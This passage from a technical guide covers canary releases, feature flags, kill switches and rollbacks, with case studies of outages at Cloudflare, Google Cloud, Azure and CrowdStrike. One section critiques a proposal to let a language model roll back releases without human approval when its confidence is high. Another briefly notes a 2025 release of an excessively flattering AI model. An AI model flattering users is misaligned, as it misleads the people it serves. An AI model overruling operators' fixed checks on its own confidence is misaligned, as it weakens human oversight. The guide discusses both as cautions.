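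The operators of the hypothetical service can run a simple sequential test by keeping a score that starts at 1. They multiply the score by 4/3 for each failed request in the canary and by 2/3 for each in the baseline, and they revert the release if the score reaches 20. If the release is harmless and the groups receive equal traffic, the next failure is equally likely to come from either group, so the average multiplier is 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

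If the release doubles the error rate, twice as many failures come from the canary as from the baseline, and the score reaches 20 after about three minutes on average, faster than the fixed test. If the new version fails on every request, the score passes 20 after 11 failures, which takes about a tenth of a second. Operators still need to set a maximum waiting time, because a harmless release may never produce a clear result.

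Both kinds of test assume that failures are independent, but one phone that automatically retries a failing request 11 times could raise the score above 20 by itself. Counting affected users instead of failed requests reduces this risk.

### When most releases are harmless

Suppose a company makes 1,000 releases in a year, 20 of them bad in the way described above, and tests each one with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power.

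| | Bad releases | Harmless releases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled back | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |

Only 18 of the 67 rollbacks, or 27%, are justified. The test is working as designed, but harmless releases are so much more common that the small percentage it flags by mistake outnumbers the bad ones. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce the rollbacks to about 28, nearly two thirds of them justified. Each group would then need about 39,000 requests, which would take 6.5 minutes instead of 4.3, and each bad release would cause about 13 more failures before the test ends.

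False alarms waste time and lead engineers to override real ones. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which users of Google's tool disregarded a failed canary and pushed out a broken release. The tool also learns from past releases which differences are normal, so if someone keeps retrying a dangerous release, it can eventually stop flagging the danger.

In a similar case at Azure, the monitoring system Gandalf stopped an update to the service that manages computing resources because failures had appeared in a different component. The team responsible for the update considered the failures irrelevant, and the release manager overrode the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot regions for the same reason. This time the team investigated, found that its update was the cause, and had a fix in place by the time customers in those regions reported problems.

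When machines in Azure begin to fail, Gandalf has to identify which deployment, if any, is responsible. This is harder than judging a single canary because Azure starts more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) receive several on the same day. Gandalf forecasts the normal number of each kind of fault from the previous 30 days and flags any value more than four standard deviations from the forecast.

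Every fault then counts as a vote against the components that the machine received before it, and as a veto in favour of those it received afterwards. Gandalf adds up the votes and vetoes from all machines and calculates a score for each component:

score = Σ wᵢ × log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) ÷ (B + 1)]

P₁ is the number of votes from faults within one hour after the installation. P₂ and P₃ cover 24 and 72 hours, and P₄ covers everything up to the latest data. The weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so early faults count most. B is the number of vetoes, which come from faults in the 72 hours before the installation. If a fault was almost as common before the installation as after it, the fraction falls below 1 and its logarithm is negative.

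Gandalf also ignores a component unless it had reached at least 80% of the machines with the fault. A classifier that Microsoft trained on past cases then decides whether the fault affects enough machines and customers to justify stopping the rollout. A fast analysis of the hour before and after each installation takes about five minutes, and a slower one covering 30 days takes about three hours.

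Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software that runs on or beneath customers' virtual machines, and 92.4% of its alarms were justified. Li and colleagues also claim 100% recall, but by this they mean that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Recall normally measures the share of all real faults that a system catches, and Gandalf may have missed minor ones.

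Li and colleagues' figures for Azure's management services need similar care. Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real faults, or about 95%. Li and colleagues give its recall as 99.8%, which matches the share of all deployments in which it missed nothing. More impressively, it stopped only two of more than 1,100 harmless deployments, a far lower rate than the 5% in the worked example.

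### Canaries and AI models

Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, propose that a large language model read the canary's measurements and logs and recommend whether to extend the release, pause it or roll it back. The model could act without a person's approval if it reported a confidence above 0.8. They would extend its authority in four tiers, starting with advice only. At the third tier, it could roll back a canary that receives up to 20% of traffic.

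The sample program checks the model's confidence before it checks the fixed limits, a mistake that is easy to repeat. If the canary breaks a limit when the model's confidence is low, the program refers the decision to a person instead of rolling back immediately, and the canary stays in service until someone responds. The program should check the fixed limits first.

Baqar and colleagues describe their results as "anonymized/simulated", so they are weak evidence that the method works in production. It's also unclear what a confidence of 0.8 means. Google's tool returns only a pass or a fail (or no verdict, if its data sources are down), because Davidovič and Beyer did not want to invent confidence scores "from a meaningless heuristic". A company could check a language model by giving it data from past releases with known outcomes and counting its false alarms and misses. Without such a count,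 the model is better suited to explaining a statistical alarm than to overruling one.

AI-written code gives companies another reason to use canaries. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, write that the delivery-kitchen company CloudKitchens puts over 80% of its service releases through a canary, and over 95% of those for its most important services. They had not yet seen code quality fall, which they credit to careful human inspection, but they expect companies to need safeguards that take less work.

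About 44% of Conveyor's pipelines deploy machine-learning models, and a canary release of a model can be slow to show harm. Operators may learn that a fraud detector made a wrong decision only weeks later, when a customer disputes a payment. Until then, they can compare two models' response times but not their accuracy.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested whether a canary is worth this delay for models that operators retrain as their data change. They ran several policies on 13 streams of data, scoring each policy by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When retraining was penalized no more than a single wrong prediction, removing their two-stage canary improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. Waiting leads to more wrong predictions if the old model is getting worse and the new one is usually better.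 But the test counted all wrong predictions equally, so it doesn't show whether a canary is worthwhile for a model whose rare errors do serious harm.

### A change that skipped the stages

On 18 November 2025, much of Cloudflare's network failed because of a file that had not gone through health-mediated deployment. The file listed the features, or traits of a request, that a model used to score how likely each request was to come from a bot. Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes and sent it to all its machines to respond quickly to new attacks.

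*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), a report by the company's chief executive, traces the outage to a change engineers made to a database's access permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that produced the feature file did not specify which part of the database to read, so with the new permissions it returned many features twice. The traffic software normally used about 60 features and reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed because it had no way of handling the error.

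Engineers were applying the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so every five minutes the network might receive a good file and recover, or a bad one and fail again. This looked more like an attack than a software error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to go down at the same time, and this added to the suspicion of an attack.

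Prince's timeline puts the first customer errors at 11:28 and the first automatic detection at 11:31. At 13:05 the team reduced the damage by routing two services around the failing software. It stopped creating new files at 14:24 and sent a good file to the whole network at 14:30. Detection took three minutes and the final steps took six, but the team spent nearly all of the three hours in between finding out what to stop. The last services recovered at 17:06.

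A staged rollout of the file would have limited the damage and made the cause easier to find. Only machines in the first stage would have crashed, right after receiving the new file, while those with the old one kept working. Cloudflare already released program code in stages, but its configuration system could reach 90% of its servers within seconds. On 5 December, another instant configuration change disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. CrowdStrike's July 2024 update had also reached customers as a data file, without the staged rollout the company used for program code.

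In 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had closed the gap with Snapstone, a tool that bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it gradually, with health monitoring and automated rollback. Teams can apply it to a data file like the one in November or to a single setting like the one in December. Cloudflare also made machines keep using the old file when they can't read a new one. A machine with no old file fails open, letting customers' traffic through without a bot score. The company says the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is a reasonable inference from the design, but it is Cloudflare's own, and the company says only that "most" internal configuration changes now go out in stages.

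When a file changes every five minutes, there is little time to release each version in stages. In the hypothetical service, testing whether errors had doubled would take almost the whole five minutes. But a crash like the one in November would show within seconds, so even a 30-second first stage would have caught it. For urgent changes, operators can shorten the stages and accept that they will catch only the worst faults.

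### Faults that pass every stage

Some faults appear only after a short canary has ended. Li and colleagues found that most catastrophic problems at Azure occur within an hour of a deployment, but one update to its network software caused crashes 24 to 72 hours afterwards. The update script had missed one version of the hardware, so old firmware was running with a new driver. Gandalf caught the fault because the change was still in the canary regions. Software that runs close to the hardware may therefore need to stay in a small stage for days, although this also delays harmless updates.

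Delayed faults can also be traced to the wrong update. Another Azure update accidentally deleted a folder, with no immediate effect. A later update, to the operating system on customers' virtual machines, tried to use the folder and failed, and Gandalf identified the later update as the cause. Rolling that update back would not have restored the folder.

Waiting longer during a staged rollout won't reveal a fault if nothing runs the faulty code. Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began in code that had passed a region-by-region rollout without handling the kind of data that made it crash. Operators can send artificial requests through new code during the canary stage. They should also stage the later change that first brings the code into use, because that is when the code can first affect users.

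Other harms leave the usual measurements unchanged. Knight's defective router sent valid orders, so comparing error rates would not have revealed the problem. During Cloudflare's November outage, customers on an older version of its traffic software saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, so sites with rules against bots would have turned away many real visitors.

Harm to users' satisfaction or judgement can take longer still to detect. *Canary Release*, the article on Fowler's site, notes that an A/B test may need days to reach a statistically significant result, while operators want a canary to finish in minutes or hours. Even a long test measures only what its designers chose to record, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it released an excessively flattering model after favourable A/B tests. To catch such harms, operators need people to read samples of the output and complaints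 from the early stages, and they need the authority to hold back a release even when all its measurements look good.

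## Turning a function off with feature flags and kill switches

When operators suspect that a function is doing harm, changing a flag is often the quickest way to stop it. They can change the flag in a second, but whether the function stops depends on how the new value reaches each server and where in the program the server checks it.

### From the click to the changed behaviour

An operator turns a function off by setting its flag to off on a control page. The page writes the new value to a store, and every server has to get it from there. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) compares the usual kinds of store. If programmers write the value into the code or pass it to the program at start-up, somebody has to reinstall or restart the program to change it. A settings file is easier to edit, but usually still needs a new deployment. A shared database lets operators change values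 from a control page. Specialised stores such as Zookeeper, etcd and Consul also notify every connected server of the change. An emergency stop needs a database or one of these specialised stores.

Servers normally keep a copy of the flags in their own memory. Asking the store on every request would slow the service down and make it fail whenever the store did. Subramanian, in *The Power of the Pause Button*, recommends such local copies, along with a default for each flag in case the configuration system fails. In outline, the program looks like this:

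```
# in the background, on every server
every 10 seconds:
    reply = fetch_flags_from_store()
    if reply is complete and valid:
        flags = reply

# on every request
function is_on(name, user, default):
    if name is not in flags:
        return default
    if flags[name].killed:
        return false
    return hash(name, user.id) mod 100 < flags[name].percent

if is_on("new_checkout", user, default = false):
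    run_new_checkout(user)
else:
    run_old_checkout(user)
```

If the store sends a damaged reply or none, the server keeps using its last good copy. It uses the default only when it has no copy, such as when it started while the store was down. The hash turns the flag's name and the user's number into a fixed value between 0 and 99. A user who gets the new checkout today will therefore still get it tomorrow, and raising the percentage from 1 to 5 adds users without removing any.

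The program checks the kill setting before it checks percentages. Some systems let testers override a flag for their own requests with a browser cookie, and Hodgson warns that curious or malicious users may do the same. The kill setting must take precedence over these cookies too.

With this program, the last server turns the function off about ten seconds after the click. Work that has already passed the check still finishes, which takes another second or so for a web page. But if a program that mails 40,000 bills checks its flag only when it starts, the switch won't stop a run that has already started. The program should check before each bill or small batch.

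Operators also need to see whether the switch worked. Hodgson recommends that every system with feature flags provide a way to look up the flags' current values. An operator who can list the value on each of 5,000 servers can spot a dozen that missed the change.

### Four kinds of flag

Hodgson sorts flags by how long they last and how often the decision changes.

| Kind | Purpose | Usual life | How the decision changes |
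|---|---|---|---|
| Release flag | Keeps unfinished or untested code turned off | A week or two, sometimes longer | A new deployment is usually quick enough |
| Experiment flag | Gives groups of users different versions for comparison | Hours to weeks | By user, with the settings fixed during the test |
| Operations flag | Lets operators disable or reduce a function | Usually short, but a few kill switches stay indefinitely | Very quickly, without a deployment |
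| Permission flag | Gives a function to certain users, such as paying customers | Often years | By user, on every request |

One function can need several kinds of flag in turn. In Hodgson's example, an online shop hides its product recommendations behind a release flag while programmers build them. It then uses an experiment flag to see whether they raise revenue, and finally an operations flag to turn them off under heavy load. The code that checks the flag can stay the same, but where the flag's value is stored and who controls it should change.

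An old release flag may not work as an emergency stop. If changing its value requires a deployment, using the flag is no faster than deploying a fix. And if the flag controls a new checkout and programmers have since deleted the old one, turning the flag off leaves customers with no way to pay.

### Removing old flags

Every flag creates two code paths to maintain and test. Ten flags allow 1,024 combinations. Hodgson thinks testing them all is unnecessary because most flags don't affect one another. He would test the combination about to go live and the fallback in which the new flags are off. Each kill switch needs its own test, with the switch activated and everything else set as in production.

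Uber's engineers managed more than 6,000 flags across the company's apps, InfoQ (2020) reported. Uber's *Introducing Piranha* (2020), which announced a tool for deleting obsolete flags, says a flag becomes obsolete when every user has the new function or the company has abandoned it. The engineers said old flags had stayed in the code because the records did not make clear which were obsolete, reorganisations had changed who owned them, and developers had little incentive to remove them. Leftover code can be dangerous because an error in the flag system could make it run again, Uber warns. Knight's old code ran again when the company reused a flag.

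SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that Piranha looks for flags that nobody has modified for a set period, such as eight weeks, and checks whether they are still in active use. It then writes a code change that removes the flag and the code that can no longer run. A kill switch can look stale by this rule because operators may not touch it for years. Teams should mark it as permanent in the flag's record so that neither a tool nor an engineer cleaning up old flags deletes it.

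Research on other projects also finds that flags outlive their purpose. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) summarises several studies. In one, developers of 12 Python projects had removed 75% of their flags within 49 weeks of creating them. Hodgson suggests keeping release flags for a week or two, though the projects may also have contained flags meant to last longer. Rahman and colleagues examined 39 releases of Google's Chrome browser over five years and found that flags can add maintenance work. Another study concluded that giving each flag an owner is important for shortening its life.

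It is less clear whether old flags cause more faults. *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020) observed an increase in defects in open-source projects that adopted flags, and suggested poor control of old flags as a possible reason. But those projects may also have been changing in other ways, such as growing or releasing more often.

Some teams give each flag an expiry date or cap the number of flags. Hodgson also describes "time bombs", which make a test fail, or even stop the application from starting, if a flag remains past its expiry date. Failing a test is safe enough, but blocking startup is a bad idea in production, because a rollback could restore an older version whose flags have since expired, and that version would not run.

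### Designing a kill switch

If operators know which function is at fault, they can switch it off and leave the rest of the service working. Otherwise, they need a switch for the whole service, which cuts off all users. Most teams should have both switches and a rule for when to move from the first to the second. For example, if nobody has identified the faulty function after five minutes, the person in charge stops the service. Such a rule would have helped at Knight, where staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading.

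Each switch also needs a description that a tired engineer can understand. Hodgson contrasts the name "basic-rec-algo" with a sentence explaining that the setting selects a simpler recommendation method that is faster but much less accurate.

New functions should be off by default. Under Hodgson's convention, off gives the existing behaviour and on gives the new one. Turning a function off becomes a less reliable fallback as the function ages, because other parts of the system come to depend on it and, after years of it being on, nobody may have tested the system without it. On 19 May 2025, a configuration change at Google Cloud mistakenly disabled a flag that controlled how one component reported the state of virtual machines to others. The checks that should have made the change gradual did not operate. Many of Google's Spot machines, which are cheaper because Google can take them back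 at any time, got stuck while shutting down, and the backlog slowed the creation of other machines in some regions. The incident lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes (Google, 2025). Google's monitoring alerted engineers after 45 minutes, and they started the rollback more than six hours later.

Designers also have to decide what a server does when it loses contact with the flag store. An established checkout should keep using the last flag value it received, so that a fault in the flag store doesn't stop sales. A disconnected server, however, can't receive a command to stop. For a program that sends payments or share orders, engineers can use a lease, a permission that expires after, say, 30 seconds unless the flag store renews it. A server that loses contact then stops within 30 seconds. But an outage of the flag store also stops all payments, so a lease makes sense only where unwanted activity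 does more harm than an interruption.

When a server has no previous value to keep using, Cloudflare decides case by case whether it should fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none.

In *Feature Flag*, Fowler advises programmers to put flags only at the entry points that lead users to a new feature, which keeps the number of checks small. For a kill switch, the entry points also include scheduled jobs and requests from other programs. If the flag only hides a button on a web page, the function may still be reachable at its own address.

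A check inside the faulty program also works only while the program can run it. If the program crashes before it reads its flags, changing them has no effect, so operators need a second control outside the program. They can tell the load balancer to stop sending it requests, revoke its database password, or cut its connection to the market. The control page and flag store should not depend on the component they are meant to stop.

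### Google Cloud's red button, 12 June 2025

In June 2025, most of Google Cloud's services failed around the world even though the faulty code came with a kill switch. Subramanian says that teams can use flags to turn features off instantly, but overstates their safety by describing them as a route to "risk-free software delivery".

Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to a program called Service Control, which checks that each request from a customer's software is authorised and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. On 29 May Google added code for further quota checks and installed it region by region. The new code did not run during the rollout because it had to be triggered by a new policy. Google could turn the code off with a "red button", but had not put it behind a feature flag.

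At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the databases that Service Control reads. Google copies this data to all regions within seconds. Service Control had no code to handle the blank fields, so it crashed, restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers were triaging the incident |
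| Within 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were putting the red button in place |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and smaller regions began to recover |
| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | The region us-central1, in Iowa, recovered fully |

Google's (2025) preliminary report, published the next day, describes a slower recovery. It puts the start at 10:49, the end of the main disruption at 12:48 everywhere except us-central1, and the end of the incident at 13:49. The 40 minutes therefore measure the time until recovery began, and many customers waited much longer. Google does not explain why one report gives 2 hours 40 minutes and the other gives three hours.

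Engineers found the cause quickly, then spent about 15 minutes preparing the red button and another 15 rolling it out. Those two steps took about three quarters of the 40 minutes. Google doesn't say why a safety control needed so much preparation. Congdon (2025), who analysed the report, suggests that the team may have expected the button to take effect sooner. An assessment of a kill switch should include a measured time from the decision to use it until it takes effect on every server.

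Stopping the crashes was not enough in the larger regions, because many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read. Service Control lacked the usual protection, randomised exponential backoff, which spreads out the requests. With backoff, each copy waits for a random time after a failed attempt, up to one second at first, then up to two, then four. Engineers had to limit how fast new copies started and send some traffic to other databases. A kill switch plan should therefore specify how quickly the service may come back.

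The red button could not replace a flag that is off by default. The button only shortens the harm, because the new code is active everywhere from the start and the first policy that triggers it can affect every customer. A flag also limits how many people the harm can reach, because the team turns the code on for its own projects first and then region by region. At 1% exposure, the same 40 minutes would do about a hundredth of the harm. Congdon concludes that kill switches are "necessary but not sufficient".

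Google's report claims that a flag would have caught the fault in staging, but that depends on the order of events. If a policy with blank fields was already in the database when engineers turned the code on in one region, only that region would crash. If they turned it on in every region while all the policies were complete, the code would seem healthy until the first policy with blank fields crashed it everywhere, despite the flag. Preventing this also requires sending the data out in stages. Google promised to use flags and to copy data gradually, and Congdon considers the gradual copying the most important of its measures.

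Google also said it would isolate the checks so that when one breaks, Service Control fails open and lets requests through. This is reasonable for quotas, since at worst some customers would probably exceed their limits for an hour. But Service Control also checks whether requests are authorised, and skipping that check could expose private data. Google needs to decide separately for each check whether it should fail open.

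### Cloudflare's kill switch, 5 December 2025

A kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were trying to protect customers from a serious vulnerability in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory while it looks for attacks, and the engineers were gradually raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte so that it could inspect more of each request.

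During this rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They decided to turn the tool off, since they did not need it at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic. The tool depended on a rule whose action was "execute", meaning it ran another set of rules. Following their written procedure, the engineers disabled this rule with the firewall's kill switch. They had used the switch successfully in earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule.

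The switch correctly skipped the test rules, but the program then tried to store their results in an object that exists only if the rules have run. This caused an error, so visitors saw a blank page instead of the customer's website. The mistake had been in the code for years.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers began reversing the change at 09:11, 24 minutes after it went out, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. All of them used an older version of its traffic software with a standard set of firewall rules. The newer version, written in a language with stricter checks, did not fail.

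Both the change and its reversal spread within about a minute. Most of the outage occurred in the 21 minutes between the alerts and the reversal, although Cloudflare says it identified the problem soon after the change. Problems with emergency access to its own tools caused part of the delay.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create "completely unforeseen failure modes", though its author still strongly favours kill switches. The argument is right in general, but this failure was easier to foresee than most. Cloudflare names four common actions for a rule: block, log, skip and execute. Testing the kill switch on one rule for each action would probably have found the error.

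Programmers can also reduce the risk by placing the kill check before everything the function does, including the code that handles its results. Cloudflare's switch skipped the middle of the work but still ran the result-handling code at the end. Any later code that needs a result has to handle the case where there is none.

### A stop that must reach every machine

A kill switch has to take effect on every machine within seconds, but staged rollouts are designed to prevent any change from spreading that fast. If operators send the stop in stages, the harm continues on the machines that are still waiting, but sending it everywhere at once means that a faulty stop does the kind of damage Cloudflare suffered in December.

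Operators could reserve near-instant changes to the whole network for emergencies. Cloudflare's testing tool was harming nobody, so the engineers could have turned it off in stages over an hour or a day. Cloudflare has since concluded that such instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary". Staging the change with its Snapstone tool would have contained the December fault, but a function that is damaging customers' data has to be stopped faster. Cloudflare still allows for instant changes in some cases but doesn't describe them.

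A better approach is to test turning the function off gradually, before an emergency. On an ordinary day, operators turn it off for 1% of requests, compare the results with those of unchanged machines, and continue with larger shares. In an emergency, they can then turn it off everywhere at once, because the machines have already run in that state. They have to repeat the test when the surrounding code changes, and watch for effects that appear only at full scale. For example, turning off a cache for 1% of requests adds little work to the database behind it, but turning it off for all requests may overload the database.

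If nobody has rehearsed the switch, operators can try it briefly on a few machines first. Suppose a fault breaks a fifth of the requests to a service that receives 10,000 a minute. Trying the switch on 1% of the servers for 30 seconds delays the full shutoff, so about 1,000 more requests fail. If the switch is defective and breaks the whole service for 25 minutes, 250,000 fail. On these figures, the trial is worthwhile if more than about one switch in 250 is defective. A trial is less worthwhile when the harm is rapid and the stop is simple. Knight's router built up about $75 million of unwanted positions in an average half-minute, and disconnecting it probably would not have made matters worse.

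Splitting a service into independent parts makes such a trial easier. Cloudflare now keeps several copies of the system that runs customers' programs, each for a different group of customers, and sends changes to the free customers' copy first. Operators could send an urgent stop command to one copy at a time, a few seconds apart, and withhold it from the rest if the first copy fails.

Operators should also have the reversal ready before they use a kill switch. If Cloudflare's alerts had reversed the change automatically at 08:50, the outage would have lasted about four minutes instead of 25. But reversing a kill switch turns the original function back on, which is safe for a testing tool that was harming nobody. If the kill switch fails on a program that is paying the wrong people, operators should instead use a broader stop, such as cutting off the program's access to the bank.

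## Returning to the last working version

After operators turn off a faulty function, the obvious way to give it back to users is to restore the version that ran before the change. How quickly they can do this depends mostly on whether that version is still running somewhere.

### Putting the old version back

In a blue/green deployment, operators install the new version on a second set of machines and leave the old set running. *Blue/Green Deployments on AWS*, a 2021 white paper by Amazon's cloud division, describes shifting traffic between two identical environments. To roll back, operators point the load balancer at the old machines again, which can take seconds because nobody has to install anything. But operators of a service that needs 200 servers pay for 400 until they shut down the old set, and then they lose this quick way to roll back. The two sets also usually share a database,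 so switching traffic doesn't reverse anything the new version wrote there.

Most teams at AWS replace machines in place, a batch at a time. AWS engineer Clare Liguori describes the method in *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, which AWS (2021) submitted to the US standards institute NIST. The deployment system typically replaces at most 33% of a service's machines in a region at once, while the rest keep serving users. Some teams deploy to only 5% at a time so that a bad version spreads slowly, but still roll back 33% at a time. If each replacement takes four minutes, a full deployment at 5% takes 80 minutes and a full rollback at 33% takes about 12.

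A rollback this fast needs spare capacity, because two thirds of the machines must carry all the traffic while the others restart. AWS can do it because it gives every service enough machines to survive the loss of one of a region's Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centres. If a company's servers normally run at 80% of capacity, removing a third would push the rest to about 120%, and the rollback itself would cause an outage. That company has to use smaller batches, which makes the rollback slower.

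To roll back, AWS reinstalls the exact package that was running before. It never alters a package after building it, and it verifies each one with a checksum, a number calculated from the package's contents. Rebuilding the old version from source code would be riskier, because the build might pick up a newer version of an outside library.

Settings go through the same process. A typical AWS service has separate pipelines (automated sequences of tests and deployments) for its code, its settings and flags, its operating system and its servers. If a new settings file is unreadable, the settings pipeline automatically restores the previous one.

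When code and settings have separate pipelines, rolling back one can produce a combination that nobody has tried. Suppose a team installs new code on Monday and on Tuesday changes a setting that relies on it. If the team restores the old code on Wednesday, that code will run with Tuesday's setting. To avoid this, the team should restore the setting before the code. Knight Capital made its accident worse by restoring old code while orders still carried the new flag.

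### Starting a rollback from an alarm

Nobody at AWS watches most deployments. Each service has a high-severity alarm for each region, which goes off if any of several measurements crosses its threshold. These include failed requests, slow responses, processor and memory use, and failed health checks. The alarm pages the engineer on call and, if a deployment is in progress, starts a rollback.

A change to one service can break another, so the deployment system also monitors a combined alarm for all the services a team owns. If any of them has a problem, the system rolls back all the team's current deployments in that region. Some of those deployments will be harmless, but unlike Azure's Gandalf, the system doesn't have to identify which one caused the problem. This trade-off is sensible if rollbacks are quick and safe, since an unnecessary one then only delays a release.

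Each production stage also has a waiting period during which the alarm can still trigger a rollback. A typical pipeline waits at least an hour after deploying to the first machine, at least 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group of regions. A change therefore takes four or five business days to reach every region. After that, the same alarm only pages an engineer, who has to decide whether an older change is the cause.

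Someone may still have to repair things after an automated rollback. AWS therefore doesn't start automatic deployments at night, at weekends or on holidays, when engineers take longer to respond, and many teams also avoid Fridays.

Companies that rent AWS's servers can set up a simpler version themselves. AWS's *Automate rollbacks for Amazon ECS rolling deployments with CloudWatch alarms* shows the settings, which name one or more alarms to monitor while a service is deploying. The example alarm detects slow responses, so a fault that leaves response times unchanged would not trigger a rollback. The choice of alarms therefore needs as much care as the rollback itself.

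### When the old version can't read the new data

An old version that worked last week may fail today because the new version has changed the data that the old one reads. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by the engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri, names protocol changes as the most common reason a team can't roll back. He uses "protocol" to mean any agreement about how programs store or exchange data. For example, a new version might start compressing files before saving them. Once it has saved some, the team can't return to the old version, which reads files without decompressing them.

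Changing one number can have the same effect. In another of Pokkunuri's examples, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds, and each closes the connection if it receives no signal in that time. A programmer changes the interval to ten seconds. During the deployment, servers running the old code treat those running the new code as down and disconnect from them. Rolling back creates the same mixture of versions and causes the same failures.

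Other systems may also depend on the new version. Suppose a shop's payment service starts offering partial refunds on Tuesday, and the shop's website begins using them on Thursday. If operators return the payment service to Monday's version on Friday, the website's refund requests will fail, so they have to roll back the website first. As *You Can't Have a Rollback Button* puts it, web applications "do not have versions. They have a current state", which includes databases, caches and the pages already open in users' browsers. Engineers can still solve much of this problem by splitting a risky change into two.

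### A change in two steps

Suppose a shop wants to switch from storing prices in pounds to storing them in pence. Version 1 of its software saves a £12.50 order as `price: 12.50`. The new software saves it as `format: 2, price: 1250`. If the shop makes this change in one deployment, servers still running version 1 will ignore the format number, read 1250 as pounds and charge the customer £1,250. After a rollback, every server will misread every order saved in the new format the same way.

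Pokkunuri's remedy is a two-phase deployment. The first phase teaches every server to read both formats but keeps writing the old one. The second starts writing the new one. For the shop, the versions look like this:

| Version | Reads | Writes | Can safely return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pounds | Pounds | |
| 2 | Pounds and pence | Pounds | Version 1 |
| 3 | Pounds and pence | Pence | Version 2 |
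| 4 | Pence | Pence | Version 3 |

Version 2 changes nothing in the database, so the shop can roll it back safely. If version 3 proves too slow, the shop returns to version 2, which reads the £12.50 order correctly because the order has a format number, and writes new orders in pounds again. The database now holds orders in both formats, which both versions can read. But the shop can no longer return to version 1. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between the phases, until it is confident that it won't need the original version.

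Version 2 must be on every server before version 3 goes out. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of machines are healthy. That isn't enough here, because one server still running version 1 would overcharge customers. When Pokkunuri coordinated such a change for DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, he checked every server at the end of each phase. The shop can deploy version 4 only after it has rewritten all the old orders in pence.

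The shop could also limit the damage from a mistake by calling the new field `price_pence`. Version 1 would then find no price and report an error instead of charging £1,250. For changes that only add information, AWS often avoids the two phases by designing programs to keep any fields they don't recognise. If a new version adds a delivery note to an order, an old version can update the address without deleting the note.

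Reading the code often doesn't show whether a rollback is safe, so AWS tests it. Engineers install the new version on about half the machines of a test system, then on all of them, and then roll them all back. They send realistic traffic throughout, and each stage lasts long enough for every function and scheduled job to run at least once. Pokkunuri recalls faults that this kind of test missed because the old and new versions never ran side by side. Either the test system had only one server for each service, or engineers updated all its servers at once.

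### Machines that can't receive the fix

A correct rollback may not reach the machines that need it. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a data file that made them crash. It withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that came online after that were unharmed.

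The fault had been in the program since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the program expected 21 values while another supplied only 20. Earlier data files accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never tried to read it. The July file required a particular value, so the program tried to read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. Withdrawing the file was the right choice because installing a corrected program would have taken much longer. CrowdStrike had the missing check ready on 25 July and planned to make it generally available by 9 August.

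Part of the program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early as Windows starts, so a computer with the bad file could crash again before it downloaded the good one. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers manual steps for computers that could not stay online long enough. TechSpot reported that many administrators had to go to the machines in person.

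Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. It gives no figure for how many needed repair by hand, since some may have fetched the good file themselves between crashes. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the usual number of Windows computers running its software were online on 24 July, nearly six days after the withdrawal. The figure reached about 99% on 29 July, within the normal weekly variation. Both percentages include computers that never received the bad file, so the affected ones must have recovered more slowly than the percentages suggest.

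CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for these files, but the computers in the first stage still need a way to recover. Microsoft now offers one for Windows 11, described in its *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*. After several failed starts, a computer enters a separate recovery system, connects to the internet and looks for a repair. This works only if Microsoft has a repair to offer. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analysis firm, expects that staff will probably still have to deal with individual computers because of the keys that unlock encrypted disks.

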